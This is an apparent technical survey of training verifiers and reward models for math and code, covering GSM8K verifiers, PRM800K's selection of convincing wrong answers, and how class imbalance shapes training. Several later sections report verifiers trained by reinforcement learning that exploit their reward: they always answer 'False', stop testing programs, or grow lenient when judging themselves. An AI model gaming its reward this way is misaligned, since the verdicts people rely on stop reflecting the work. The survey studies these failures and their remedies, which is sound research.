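With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, which answered each problem once. OpenAI announced that its verifier system solved 55% of a set of problems, while a small sample of children aged nine to twelve scored 60% on the same set.

Cobbe and colleagues describe the gain as equivalent to a 30-fold increase in model size. However, generating 100 responses with the small model and scoring them all with the verifier takes roughly seven times as much computation as generating one response with the large model, if computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters.

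The comparison also doesn't separate the verifier's contribution from the benefit of sampling 100 times. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured the verifier's contribution separately on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter model and 96 responses per test problem. Taking the most common answer gave an error rate of 22.3%. Weighting each response's vote by its verifier score reduced this to 14.8%, so the verifier removed about a third of the errors left after unweighted voting.

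Cobbe and colleagues found that verifiers did not help when trained on few problems. They believe that the verifier then memorises the correct final answers faster than it learns what sound reasoning looks like. More responses per problem would not obviously fix this, because all the correct responses to a problem end in the same number. A verifier could label the 750,000 responses nearly perfectly by memorising the answers to the 7,500 problems.

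The experiments on verifier design are consistent with this explanation. One verifier predicted correctness only at the end of a response, while another predicted it after every token. Each token's target was the label of the whole response, so the token-level verifier had to estimate the chance of success from unfinished work. It learned more slowly at first but performed better in the end, and it was still improving when the other had begun to overfit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that predicting throughout the response helps the verifier learn to judge the reasoning instead of memorising the answer.

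The token-level verifier's advantage may be mostly protection against overfitting. With dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, the end-only verifier reached about the same accuracy as the token-level one. Dropout helped the token-level verifier only slightly. The token-level dropout experiment used 300 training responses per problem instead of 100, but it also used a different batch size and ranked 300 responses at test time, so the result is weak evidence about the value of extra training responses.

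The generator's quality mattered more than the verifier's. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse cues.

### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

To find out how often responses with flawed reasoning are labeled correct, Uesato and colleagues asked people to check the steps of responses with correct answers. Of the responses chosen by majority vote from their fine-tuned model, 11.4% contained at least one wrong step. The raters often disagreed, so the figure is 4.8% if both raters had to find an error and 18.0% if one was enough. If the 11.4% rate applied to the estimated 154,500 responses labeled correct in the original dataset, about 17,600 of them would contain a wrong step.

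The share should be larger on hard problems. Suppose a policy reasons correctly with probability q, and flawed reasoning reaches the right number with probability f. The share of correct labels that go to flawed responses is then

(1 − q)f / (q + (1 − q)f).

If f is 1%, this is 1% of the "correct" labels at q = 0.5, 16% at q = 0.05 and 50% at q = 0.01. The formula does not include the number of responses, so sampling more yields more "correct" labels but does not lower the share that are wrong.

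Human checks support the pattern. Brown and colleagues graded the reasoning in GSM8K responses with correct answers. They found no flaws in 30 responses to problems with pass rates above 75%, and flaws in four of 42 responses to problems with pass rates of at most 25%, excluding a problem with a wrong answer key. Both samples are small. Flawed reasoning is much more common on competition problems. *ProcessBench* (2024) reports wrong steps in 32.2% of correct-answer responses to OlympiadBench and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH.

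A verifier can partly overcome these wrong labels. Uesato and colleagues found that when verifiers were trained only on final answers, their predictions were closer to human judgements of the steps than to the training labels. Choosing responses with such a verifier reduced the share with flawed reasoning from 11.4% to 4.4%, although the ranges from the two raters overlap. A likely reason is that sound reasoning consistently leads to the right answer but a given mistake does so only occasionally, so most responses containing that mistake are still labelled incorrect. This should work less well on very hard problems, where flawed responses can make up half of those labelled correct. Uesato and colleagues caution that their finding may be specific to GSM8K.

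### Ranking responses at test time

Cobbe and colleagues also used 100 responses per problem at test time, as candidates for the verifier to rank rather than as training data. When they varied the number of candidates but kept the verifier trained on 100 responses per problem, accuracy rose up to 400 candidates and then declined.

"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" suggests that a larger search eventually finds incorrect responses that the verifier scores above correct ones. If one response in 1,000 is incorrect but scores higher than any correct one, a set of 100 contains such a response about 10% of the time, and a set of 3,200 contains one 96% of the time. Taking a vote among the highest-scoring responses gives some protection, because a single misleading response can no longer decide the answer. The best results came from a vote among the top three to five responses when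 there were 100, and among about the top 30 when there were 3,200.

Brown and colleagues later found a similar limit with a newer model and a general-purpose reward model. Going from 100 to 10,000 responses per problem raised coverage on their MATH problems to nearly 100%, but it raised the best result from any selection method only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting levels off because a rare correct answer cannot become the most common one. Their reward model also failed to identify these rare correct answers, though a good enough one could.

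The number of candidates at which selection stops improving depends on the verifier and the problems. *AgentV-RL* (2026) trained verifiers with reinforcement learning and tested them on 32, 64 and 128 candidates. With its 4-billion-parameter Qwen verifier, accuracy on MATH500, a 500-problem test set, rose from 73.8% with 32 candidates to 76.2% with 64 and 79.0% with 128. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed close to 93%. With a Llama verifier, accuracy barely improved on either set.

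Coverage also overstates what better selection could achieve, because it counts problems for which the generator reached the correct answer only through flawed reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses to problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition. The gap between coverage and best-of-n was considerably smaller when they counted only responses with sound reasoning.

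### Recipes with four responses per problem

Verifier projects in the next few years used similar numbers of training responses per problem. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96, and a later outcome verifier for the harder MATH problems again used 100. Hosseini and colleagues used 48, in three rounds of 16, with an improved generator in each round.

Some recent recipes use far fewer responses per problem. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) describes a verifier that writes out its checking before giving a verdict. To build its training data, the recipe starts with four responses to each MATH problem. GPT-4o then writes four checks of each response, and the recipe keeps the checks with the right verdict and balances the correct and incorrect cases. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also uses four responses per problem, for a verifier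 trained on GSM8K.

| Verifier | Training problems | Responses per problem | Total responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | 7,500 from GSM8K | 100 | 750,000 |
| Uesato and colleagues | 7,118 from GSM8K | 96 | about 683,000 |
| Hosseini and colleagues | about 7,500 from GSM8K | 48 | about 360,000 |
| *When To Solve, When To Verify* | 7,500 from MATH | 4 | 30,000 |
| Oh and colleagues | 2,000 from GSM8K | 4 | 8,000 |

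Oh and colleagues worked with diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in instead of writing strictly from left to right. Their verifier scores both unfinished and complete responses, and each unfinished response gets the label of its final answer, much as in the token-level verifier of 2021. One part of the training loss gives correct and incorrect responses equal total weight, however many there are of each, and the other compares correct and incorrect responses to the same question.

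Their generator solved 68.7% of the GSM8K test problems with a randomly chosen response. Majority voting among four responses solved 75.7%, and the verifier solved 82.2%, close to the 85.4% of problems for which at least one of the four was correct.

With four responses per problem, only 488 of the 1,319 test problems (37%) had both correct and incorrect responses. The share would have been 77% if every problem had the average pass rate of 0.687. The verifier could affect accuracy only on those 488 problems, and the reported accuracies imply that it chose a correct response on about 91% of them, compared with 55% for a random choice. If the same share of training questions had both kinds of response, only about 740 of the 2,000 would have provided pairs for the comparison part of the loss.

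Four responses per problem might not have been enough in 2021. Oh and colleagues' generator solved more than three times the share of problems that the 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model did, so correct responses were much easier to collect. Their verifier also chose among only four candidates, which gave it far fewer chances to overrate an incorrect response than a set of 100 would.

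## PRM800K: uniform sampling against chosen wrong answers

The 2021 verifier learned from whatever responses its generator produced. Two years later, OpenAI researchers, several of them from the same team, tried choosing the responses instead. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) mainly studied which kind of label trains the best reward model on MATH problems. Because human labels were expensive, the researchers also had to decide which responses to label.

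### One label per response or one per step

*Outcome supervision* gives each response a single label, usually from its final answer. *Process supervision* gives each step its own label, so somebody has to read the working. The two can disagree, as four responses to the cookie problem show:

| Response | Outcome label | Step labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 dozen is 24; 4 × 24 = 96; 96 / 16 = 6 | correct | correct, correct, correct |
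| 2 dozen is 24; 4 × 24 = 96; 96 / 16 = 8 | incorrect | correct, correct, incorrect |
| 4 + 2 = 6 dozen; 6 dozen is 72; 72 / 16 = 4.5 | incorrect | incorrect |
| 4 + 2 = 6, so each person gets 6 | correct | incorrect |

Labelling stops at the first mistake, so the third response has only one step label. Lightman and colleagues chose this rule to keep the comparison between outcome and process supervision fair. Both show that an incorrect response contains a mistake, and process supervision adds only the location of the first one.

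A process reward model predicts the probability that each step is correct. Lightman and colleagues ranked whole responses by the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60 and two such steps give 0.90, so the product slightly favours short responses. Using the lowest step probability instead made little difference, with 77.6% of test problems solved compared with 78.2% for the product.

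### Two training sets for GPT-4

Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned the large outcome model from GPT-4, following the 2021 recipe closely. They sampled 100 responses per problem uniformly, keeping whatever the generator produced without rebalancing correct and incorrect responses. Checking the final answers took almost no effort.

People had to read the responses used to train the process model, and a response with an obvious mistake would have wasted their time. The researchers therefore showed them mostly *convincing wrong-answer* responses, which ended in the wrong answer but received a high score from the best process model at the time. If the answer key is right, the model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. The researchers collected most of the labels in ten rounds. In each round, they sampled responses to every problem, ranked them, sent the most convincing wrong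 ones to the labellers and retrained the model on all the labels so far.

The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 responses to 12,000 problems, or roughly six responses per problem. Only 14.2% of the responses end in a correct solution, but 73.1% of the steps are correct, because a response that first goes wrong at its seventh step still supplies six correct steps.

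Lightman and colleagues considered PRM800K unsuitable for training the outcome model on its own, because the selection had skewed it so heavily towards wrong answers. They tried adding uniformly sampled responses to it, but this gave no improvement over uniform samples alone. An uneven balance need not spoil a verifier's ranking, as the next section explains, but the way this imbalance arose could do harm. The selection picked wrong answers because they were convincing, while right answers mostly entered the dataset by other routes. An outcome model might therefore learn to treat convincing working as a sign of a wrong answer. Step labels reduce this risk somewhat, since most of the steps in a convincing wrong response are labelled "correct".

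Lightman and colleagues report that selecting among 1,860 responses per problem with the process model solved 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome model and 69.6% for majority voting. These figures cannot isolate the effect of step labels because the models' training sets also differed. The outcome model's set was about ten times larger, was sampled uniformly, and shared no responses with the process model's set.

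### From one response per problem to 200

To separate these factors, Lightman and colleagues switched to small models, pretrained with about 200 times less compute than GPT-4. They used the large process model instead of human labellers, which made labels cheap enough for many training runs.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" sampled between one and 200 responses per problem from a small generator and labelled each set in three ways. For process supervision, a large reward model labelled the steps up to the first mistake, counting a step as incorrect if it gave the negative label a probability above 20%. For one version of outcome supervision, the same model marked a response correct only if every step passed. The other version checked only the final answer. All three methods labelled the same responses, so any difference between the trained reward models came from the labels. Each reward model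 then chose among 500 responses to each test problem.

Process supervision worked best at every training set size. With 200 responses per problem, outcome labels from the large model also worked noticeably better than labels from the final answer. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to responses like the last one in the cookie table, which the large model can mark incorrect.

More responses helped too, but with steeply diminishing returns. The researchers plotted the share of problems solved against the number of labelled responses on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on such a plot means that every doubling adds the same number of points, so going from 100 responses to 200 helps only as much as going from one to two. The scores range from about 25% to about 60%. Going from one response to 200 takes between seven and eight doublings, so each doubling added less than five points on average,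 even for the best method.

The trend also helps to explain an apparent conflict with Uesato and colleagues, who found outcome and process supervision about equally accurate on GSM8K. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data. In their trend, a little process supervision does about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and Uesato and colleagues used less data for process supervision than for outcome supervision.

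### Choosing the training set from 1,000 responses

The selection experiment used the same small models and the same labels from the large process model. It ran as follows:

1. Train a small process model, the *selector*, on one response per problem.
2. Sample 1,000 responses to each problem and score them all with the selector.
3. Choose N of them. Fill 80% of the places with the wrong-answer responses that the selector scores highest, and the other 20% with the highest-scoring responses that remain, right or wrong.
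4. Label the steps of the chosen responses with the large process model and train a new reward model on them.

When N is 10, the training set for each problem contains the eight most convincing wrong answers and the two most convincing of the remaining answers. Those two keep the set from consisting almost entirely of wrong answers. Any right answers in the set are also convincing, so it is harder to predict whether an answer is right from how convincing it is.

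Lightman and colleagues estimate that choosing responses this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling uniform samples. At that rate, 77 chosen responses per problem would train as good a reward model as 200 uniform ones. Choosing which incorrect responses to label therefore helped more than doubling the dataset would have, and doubling a dataset with 100 responses per problem means labelling another hundred for each.

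The factor of 2.6 is a rough average. The researchers obtained it by comparing the slopes of two fitted lines, but on a logarithmic scale a constant factor would produce parallel lines. If the slopes differ, the advantage changes with N. It must also disappear by N = 1,000, where the trainer takes the whole pool.

At 200 responses per problem, the largest size tested, the reward model fell slightly below the trend. Lightman and colleagues suggest that 200 is too large a share of a pool of 1,000, which leaves too little variety to select from. The arithmetic makes this plausible. On a problem with a pass rate of 0.5, the pool holds about 500 wrong answers. A training set of 10 uses the most convincing 1.6% of them, whereas a set of 200 uses the most convincing 32%. Above a pass rate of 0.84, the pool has fewer than 160 wrong answers, so a set of 200 uses them all, convincing or not. The paper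 reports no run with a larger pool, which would have tested this explanation, and one point slightly below a fitted line could also be chance.

Choosing which responses to label reduces the number of labels needed but increases the number of samples. Training on 100 chosen responses works as well as training on 260 uniformly sampled ones, but the trainer has to generate and score 1,000 to find those 100. This is worthwhile when people have to read every step. When a checker can label responses without human effort, generating 260 and training on all of them is more efficient, unless the computation used to train the reward model matters more than the computation used for sampling.

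The chosen sets also differed from uniform samples in several ways at once: both their wrong and right answers were more convincing, and on most problems the proportion of the two was probably different. Lightman and colleagues could have measured how much of the gain came from the proportion alone by picking answers at random within an 80:20 split of wrong to right. They never varied the proportion by itself, so although 80:20 worked, there is no evidence that it is the best ratio.

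"Let's Verify Step by Step" did not test the exact procedure behind PRM800K, because collecting a second human-labelled dataset for comparison would have cost too much. That procedure retrained the selecting model between rounds. When the researchers tried this with the small models, the process became unstable for reasons they could not find, and the resulting reward models were no better than those from a fixed selector.

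### Later tests of hard incorrect responses

*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of similar size from choosing responses by uncertainty. Its 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model has many small output layers, each of which predicts whether each step is correct. If the layers disagree, or their average prediction is close to undecided, a stronger model labels the response. Otherwise the response is skipped. With half the labels, this method matched training on the full pool of 100,000 responses. With the same number of labels, it scored 3.3 points higher than random selection on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step.

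Duan and colleagues chose their uncertainty thresholds by trying a dozen combinations on the benchmark they used for evaluation, which biases the best result upward, though most of the combinations beat random selection. Their rule selects responses, right or wrong, for which the reward model's scores are uncertain, whereas Lightman and colleagues (2023) mainly selected responses that the model scored confidently but incorrectly.

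The missing control for balance has a partial substitute in work on problems with images. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, started from 565,096 responses whose steps already had automatic labels. The labelling method continues each step 16 times and calls the step correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. They trained one reward model on each of three quarters of this collection:

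| Quarter of the data | Incorrect steps | Average success rate of continuations | Rank of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with both correct and incorrect steps first | 11.0% | 0.72 | best |
| Responses with the lowest success rates | 12.6% | 0.60 | second |
| Random | 3.6% | 0.86 | third |

Training on either chosen quarter of the data worked better than training on the random quarter, so more incorrect steps helped at a fixed size. But the quarter with the most incorrect steps did not perform best. Li, Huang and colleagues attribute this to unreliable labels, because a step counts as correct even if only one of 16 continuations from it succeeds, and that continuation may have succeeded by fixing a mistake. When they ranked responses by both the mix of labels and the reliability of the correct ones, training on a tenth of the data worked as well as training on all of it.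 These results concern the mix of steps within a response, so they may not apply to sets of whole responses with one label each.

Unreliable labels are also why *AceMath* (2024) does the opposite of Lightman and colleagues and trains on the *least* convincing incorrect responses. For its outcome reward model, *AceMath* sampled four responses per problem from each of 14 language models, 56 in total. An automatic checker compared them with answers from GPT-4o-mini, and an existing reward model ranked them. *AceMath* then drew six responses per problem, balanced between correct and incorrect, from the 14 highest-scoring correct ones and the 14 lowest-scoring incorrect ones. It dropped problems whose responses were all correct or all incorrect. This method beat random sampling, but the comparison also changed how correct responses were chosen.

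Such a checker sometimes rejects a right answer because of its format, and a good reward model will score that response highly. Suppose 500 responses are labelled "incorrect" but five of them are really correct. If the reward model ranks those five at the top, five of the eight most convincing "incorrect" responses have the wrong label. Eight drawn at random would include a mislabelled response only about 8% of the time. Lightman and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they used the final answer only to find responses, and people or the large process model then labelled the steps. Choosing convincing wrong answers is therefore much safer with a second, better source of labels than with the checker alone.

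A trainer can also generate hard mistakes. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained one model to rewrite correct steps as incorrect ones while a reward model learned to detect them. The rewriter gets a reward of 1 if its incorrect step passes as correct, 0 if the reward model detects it and −1 if the step is still correct. As the reward model improves, only subtler mistakes go undetected. Half of the steps used to train the reward model are correct, and half come from current and past versions of the rewriter.

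Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest trained rival, though a plain average of the benchmark scores they list gives about 2.3. The rival's data came from a different method, so the gain can't be attributed to the difficulty of the mistakes alone. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) also rejects random incorrect steps from other problems because they are often too easy. It instead takes a later step from the same solution and presents it before it follows from the preceding steps. This expands about 26,000 training pairs from PRM800K to roughly 220,000 without further human labels. However, the paper rejects random steps on design grounds and doesn't directly compare the two approaches.

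With newer models, the number of human labels matters less than it did in 2023. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model to write out a check of each step before judging it. They sampled checks from a larger model and kept 1,000 whose verdicts agreed with the human labels in PRM800K, using about 8,000 step labels in total. The trained model beat a conventional process reward model on ProcessBench, although the conventional one was built on the same 14-billion-parameter model and trained on all 712,000 labels. Writing out the checks takes much more compute per verdict, and part of the trained model's skill comes from the larger model that wrote the examples.

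## Verifiers that learn to guess the commoner label

Khalifa and colleagues trained their verifier to imitate checks written by a larger model. Reinforcement learning can also train a verifier that writes critiques. The verifier reads a problem and a response, writes a critique and ends with a verdict such as "True" or "False". The trainer samples several critiques of the same response and gives each a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the checker's label and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to grade the critiques themselves. GRPO then uses these rewards to update the verifier.

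A verifier can earn much of this reward without reading the responses. If 75% of the responses in the training set are incorrect, a verifier that always answers "False" earns 0.75 on average. A verifier that correctly judges 70% of the correct responses and 70% of the incorrect ones earns only 0.70, so training favours always answering "False" over judging the responses with imperfect accuracy.

Let q be the share of incorrect responses, t the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, and f the share of incorrect responses that it accepts. Its average reward is (1 − q)t + q(1 − f), and a constant "False" earns q. Judging each response pays better only if

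t / f > q / (1 − q).

On a set that is 75% incorrect, a verifier is more accurate than always guessing "incorrect" only if it is more than three times as likely to accept a correct response as an incorrect one. At 85% incorrect, the ratio must exceed about 5.7. On a balanced set, it only has to exceed 1.

GRPO also makes it hard for a verifier to stop giving the same verdict on every response. Suppose a new verifier is equally likely to output "True" for every response. Each incorrect response then pushes it towards "False" as strongly as each correct one pushes it towards "True", so with three incorrect responses to every correct one, it learns to output "False". Once it outputs "False" 99% of the time, only 15% of groups of 16 critiques contain a "True". In the other groups, all the verdicts are the same, so there is no gradient, even when every verdict is wrong.

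### Mirror-Critique and one-to-one sampling

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) encountered this drift in *Critique to Verify* with their method, Mirror-Critique. They first trained a policy, the solver, on mathematics problems and saved the responses it wrote during training. A small Qwen model then compared each response with a reference solution and wrote a critique, and they kept the critiques whose verdict agreed with the checker. A critique can be unsound even when its verdict is right, and people judged roughly four in five of a small sample accurate. They fine-tuned the verifier on the kept critiques before reinforcement learning, because the untrained model often just repeated its instructions or the response.

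When about 75% of the responses in the reinforcement learning set were incorrect, the verifier quickly moved towards answering "False" every time. Yang and colleagues then sampled equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, and the drift stopped. They also restricted this stage to problems on which the solver's accuracy was below 60%, so that the verifier would train on correct answers that are in the minority. This filter removes the problems with the highest share of correct responses, so the remaining pool is more imbalanced and has a greater need for balanced sampling.

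At test time the solver writes 16 responses to each problem, and the verifier writes 16 critiques of each response. Each response counts as a vote for its answer, weighted by the fraction of its critiques that give the verdict "True", plus 0.15. The scores below are percentages of problems solved across five mathematics benchmarks combined.

| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter solver | 7-billion-parameter solver |
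|---|---|---|
| One response | 49.2 | 57.3 |
| Majority vote | 55.7 | 61.8 |
| Vote weighted by the verifier before reinforcement learning | 55.5 | 62.2 |
| Vote weighted by the final verifier | 58.2 | 63.0 |

A verifier that always said "False" would give every response the same weight, 0.15, resulting in an ordinary majority vote. Full collapse would therefore have lowered the score by 2.5 points with the small solver and 1.2 with the larger one. But these scores don't isolate the effect of balancing, because the last two rows differ by the whole reinforcement learning stage, including the 60% filter, and Yang and colleagues give no benchmark score for a verifier trained on the unbalanced set. Their evidence for one-to-one sampling is that the drift disappeared from the training curves.

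The system also uses these weights to decline to answer when the "True" share behind its chosen answer is below 0.20. Yang and colleagues give 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, so a collapsed verifier would score zero because it would decline every problem. The average score, multiplied by 100, rose from 11.4 with majority voting to 32.7 for the small solver, and from 23.6 to 31.3 for the larger one. In the larger system, the verifier had already reached 30.2 before reinforcement learning.

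### A code judge that has to break the program

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, encountered this problem in competitive programming and changed the reward instead of the data. They trained a judge called ARBITER from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. It receives a problem and one program, can run its own code in a sandbox, and then submits a verdict. An online judge with hidden tests provides the true label. The training pool holds 20,000 programs that language models wrote for 6,145 problems, and 85% of them failed the hidden tests.

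In a trial run, Deng and colleagues rewarded the judge for its verdict alone. Training reward rose, but accuracy on separate validation problems stayed between 56% and 58%. The judge also tested the programs less. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per attempt to below one, and the share of attempts without any rose from 45% to more than 70%. A judge that rejects everything is right on 85% of this pool, and Deng and colleagues consider the trends consistent with that shortcut. This evidence is indirect, since a judge might also stop using tools because they weren't helping.

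Their remedy makes most rejections earn their credit. A judge that rejects a program also submits a short script that generates an input on which the program should fail. The credit for a faulty program then builds up in steps:

| Achievement | Credit |
|---|---|
| The verdict rejects the program | 0.05 |
| The script runs | 0.05 |
| The input is legal under the problem's rules | 0.10 |
| The program fails on that input | 0.75 |
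| The verdict names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

A verifier that accepts a correct program receives a reward of 1.00 immediately, because failing to find a bug doesn't prove that a program is correct. Programs that don't compile need no input.

Ignoring compile errors, a judge that rejects every program without evidence now averages a reward of about 0.04 per program instead of 0.85. Submitting valid inputs that don't break the program raises this to about 0.17, and accepting every program gets 0.15. A judge that breaks 40% of the faulty programs, roughly the untrained model's rate on the test benchmarks, gets about 0.32 from those programs alone, which is more than it would get by giving every program the same verdict.

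The new reward tilts the judge towards acceptance. If the judge fails to find an input that breaks the program, rejecting the program earns at most 0.20, while accepting it earns 1.00 if the program is good. Accepting then has the higher expected reward unless the judge is more than about 80% sure that the program is faulty. Deng and colleagues tried subtracting 0.5 for each wrong acceptance, which lowers that threshold to below 60%. On the harder part of their benchmark, the share of accepted programs that were good rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the share of good programs that the judge accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. They left the penalty out of the final version.

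Training raised the judge's accuracy on this benchmark from 71.4% to 87.4%. Two-thirds of the benchmark's programs are faulty, so rejecting every program would score 66.7%. The share of faulty programs that the judge could break, measured across two benchmarks, rose from 40.6% to 62.7%. These gains come from the whole training recipe, which Deng and colleagues did not compare with a verdict-only run on a balanced pool. Their experiment shows that a verdict-only reward failed on an unbalanced pool, but it does not show whether requiring evidence works better than one-to-one sampling.

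### CoVerRL's argument for equal numbers

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for balance. The method uses no answer key. A single model writes 32 responses to a problem, and the most common answer counts as correct. The model then critiques up to eight responses with that answer. If it judges most of them correct, it writes the same number of critiques of a response with the rarest answer, which counts as incorrect.

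Their argument follows from the identity that sets the size of a GRPO update, with verdicts in place of answers. Suppose the verifier outputs a bare verdict and says "correct" with probability a. The log-odds of that verdict are ℓ = log(a / (1 − a)), and σ = √(a(1 − a)) is the standard deviation of the reward. For a response that counts as correct, the expected update in a large group is σ times the gradient of ℓ. For an incorrect response it has the opposite sign. Equal numbers of critiques on both sides give a total proportional to

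σ₊ × ∇ℓ₊ − σ₋ × ∇ℓ₋,

where the plus sign marks the correct response and the minus sign the incorrect one. If σ₊ and σ₋ are equal, the update widens the gap between the two log-odds, much as DPO does for a pair of responses. Any general inclination to say "correct" or "incorrect" cancels out. With three times as many critiques of incorrect responses, the second term has three times the weight, and training lowers the general inclination to say "correct" along with everything else.

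Pan and colleagues write the formula with log-probabilities and a factor of 2σ, a form that is exact only when a is 0.5. The log-odds version holds for any a and supports the same conclusion.

They add that the two weights help correct a lopsided verifier. If it accepts 95% of correct responses and 50% of incorrect ones, σ₊ is 0.22 and σ₋ is 0.50, so the update concentrates on the incorrect responses, where the verifier is weak. This correction weakens as the verifier gets closer to giving every response the same verdict, because both weights then approach zero.

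Pan and colleagues' supporting experiment doesn't isolate the effect of balancing the labels. They combined majority-vote labels with *PAG* (2025), an earlier method in which a model verifies its answer and then revises it, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model without forcing equal numbers of correct and incorrect labels. The verifier ended up rejecting almost every answer, whether correct or incorrect, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to almost zero. CoVerRL stayed stable, but it also replaced the optimisation algorithm PPO with GRPO, so we can't tell from the comparison which change prevented the collapse. Pan and colleagues also removed other components of CoVerRL one at a time, but none of those runs changed only the balance.

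They attribute the collapse to how varied the responses are as well as to their numbers. In their view, responses that share the majority answer tend to contain similar reasoning, while incorrect responses vary widely, so the verifier overfits to the features of incorrect ones.

Training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses doesn't prevent every failure of this kind. When Pan and colleagues turned off the model's extended reasoning, its critiques shrank from more than 500 tokens to almost none within 100 steps, leaving little more than a verdict. Verification accuracy fell even though the training set was still balanced.

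*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the opposite collapse, in which a verifier outputs "Yes" for nearly everything. This can happen when a model's own verdicts serve as its reward, because the model can raise its reward by becoming more lenient. Rebalancing the labels would not remove that incentive. Length can also bias the verdicts. GRPO commonly divides each critique's weight among its tokens, and *ProofVerifier* (2026) finds that this gives too much weight to short, superficial acceptances early in training.

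### Why a scoring verifier can keep an uneven mix

The 2021 verifier and the unbalanced outcome model of 2023 trained on whatever mix their generators produced, and both still ranked responses usefully. They output a probability instead of a verdict. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for such a model, is lowest when the output equals the true probability that the response is correct. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of that probability split into two parts:

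log-odds = log(likelihood among correct responses / likelihood among incorrect responses) + log(share correct / share incorrect).

Only the second part depends on the mix. If a trainer discards a random two-thirds of the incorrect responses, changing the ratio of correct to incorrect from 1:3 to 1:1, every log-odds score ideally rises by ln 3, or about 1.1. A probability of 0.10 becomes 0.25, and 0.40 becomes 0.67. The responses stay in the same order, so best-of-n selects the same one.

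Rewarding verdicts for accuracy removes this protection. If one response has a 40% chance of being correct and another has a 5% chance, "False" is more likely to be the right verdict for both. A verifier that has fully learned this ends all 16 critiques of each response with "False", so its share of "True" verdicts can no longer rank them.

Statisticians have long known about the log-odds shift in logistic regression, a simple model that outputs a probability. In *Zero-Complement Extrapolation* (2026), a method that trains on artificial class proportions recovers the direction of the coefficients accurately, while the artificial proportions affect the intercept, or constant term. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of resampling methods, describes experiments in which balancing the training data did not improve a model's ranking of cases. Balancing made the estimated probabilities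 of the rarer class far too high and improved the trade-off between the two kinds of error only as much as moving the decision threshold did. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models of medical risk, in which the ranking barely changed and the probabilities became less accurate.

Reward models for mathematics provide a more direct test. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trained one with cross-entropy on unpaired, unbalanced responses. It averaged 48.4% in best-of-n selection, higher than most of the open reward models compared. Randomly discarding responses from the more common class to balance the whole dataset made the results worse.

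The shift is constant only if the verifier has learned the likelihoods well, and it may have too few examples of the rarer class to do that. A set of 10,000 responses with a 1% pass rate contains only 100 correct responses to learn from. Moving the threshold can't make up for having too few examples.

A constant shift also matters when a method uses the size of a score as well as its rank. With a threshold of 0.5, the response whose score rises from 0.40 to 0.67 goes from rejected to accepted. The shift can also change which answer wins a weighted vote. Suppose one response scores 0.40 and two others, which agree on a different answer, score 0.15 each. The single response wins by 0.40 to 0.30, but after the shift the pair wins by 0.69 to 0.67. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) advises against resampling because its reward model estimates whether a response is acceptable at all, and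 resampling distorts the zero point of that scale.

Matters are worse when the proportions change by a different amount for each problem, as they do when a trainer balances correct and incorrect responses separately for each one. The log-odds of correctness then stay the same for a problem with a pass rate of 0.5 but rise by ln 9, or about 2.2, for one with a pass rate of 0.1. In theory, responses to the same problem keep their order, but scores from different problems are no longer comparable, and no single threshold can correct for the different shifts.

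When a dataset has equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses overall, a verifier can still score above chance by recognising which problems are easy. Suppose the dataset starts with equal numbers of responses to problems with pass rates of 0.5 and 0.1, and incorrect responses are discarded at random until the whole set is balanced. About 70% of the remaining responses to the easier problems are then correct, and 79% of those to the harder problems are incorrect. A verifier that gives each kind of problem its more common label is right 74% of the time. Yang and colleagues' one-to-one sampling removes the advantage of always answering "False", but it does not by itself stop a verifier from guessing based on a problem's difficulty.

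### Choosing a remedy

Discarding responses to balance the labels loses information. As a rough guide, the noise in a verifier's estimate of the difference between correct and incorrect responses is proportional to 1/n₊ + 1/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of each. The table applies this to a policy with a pass rate of 0.25.

| Remedy | Responses generated | Correct + incorrect used | Relative variance |
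|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,000 | 250 + 750 | 1 |
| Discard the commoner class | 1,000 | 250 + 250 | 1.5 |
| Give correct responses triple weight | 1,000 | 250 + 750 | 1 |
| Sample more, then discard | 2,000 | 500 + 500 | 0.75 |
| Sample more and keep everything | 2,000 | 500 + 1,500 | 0.5 |

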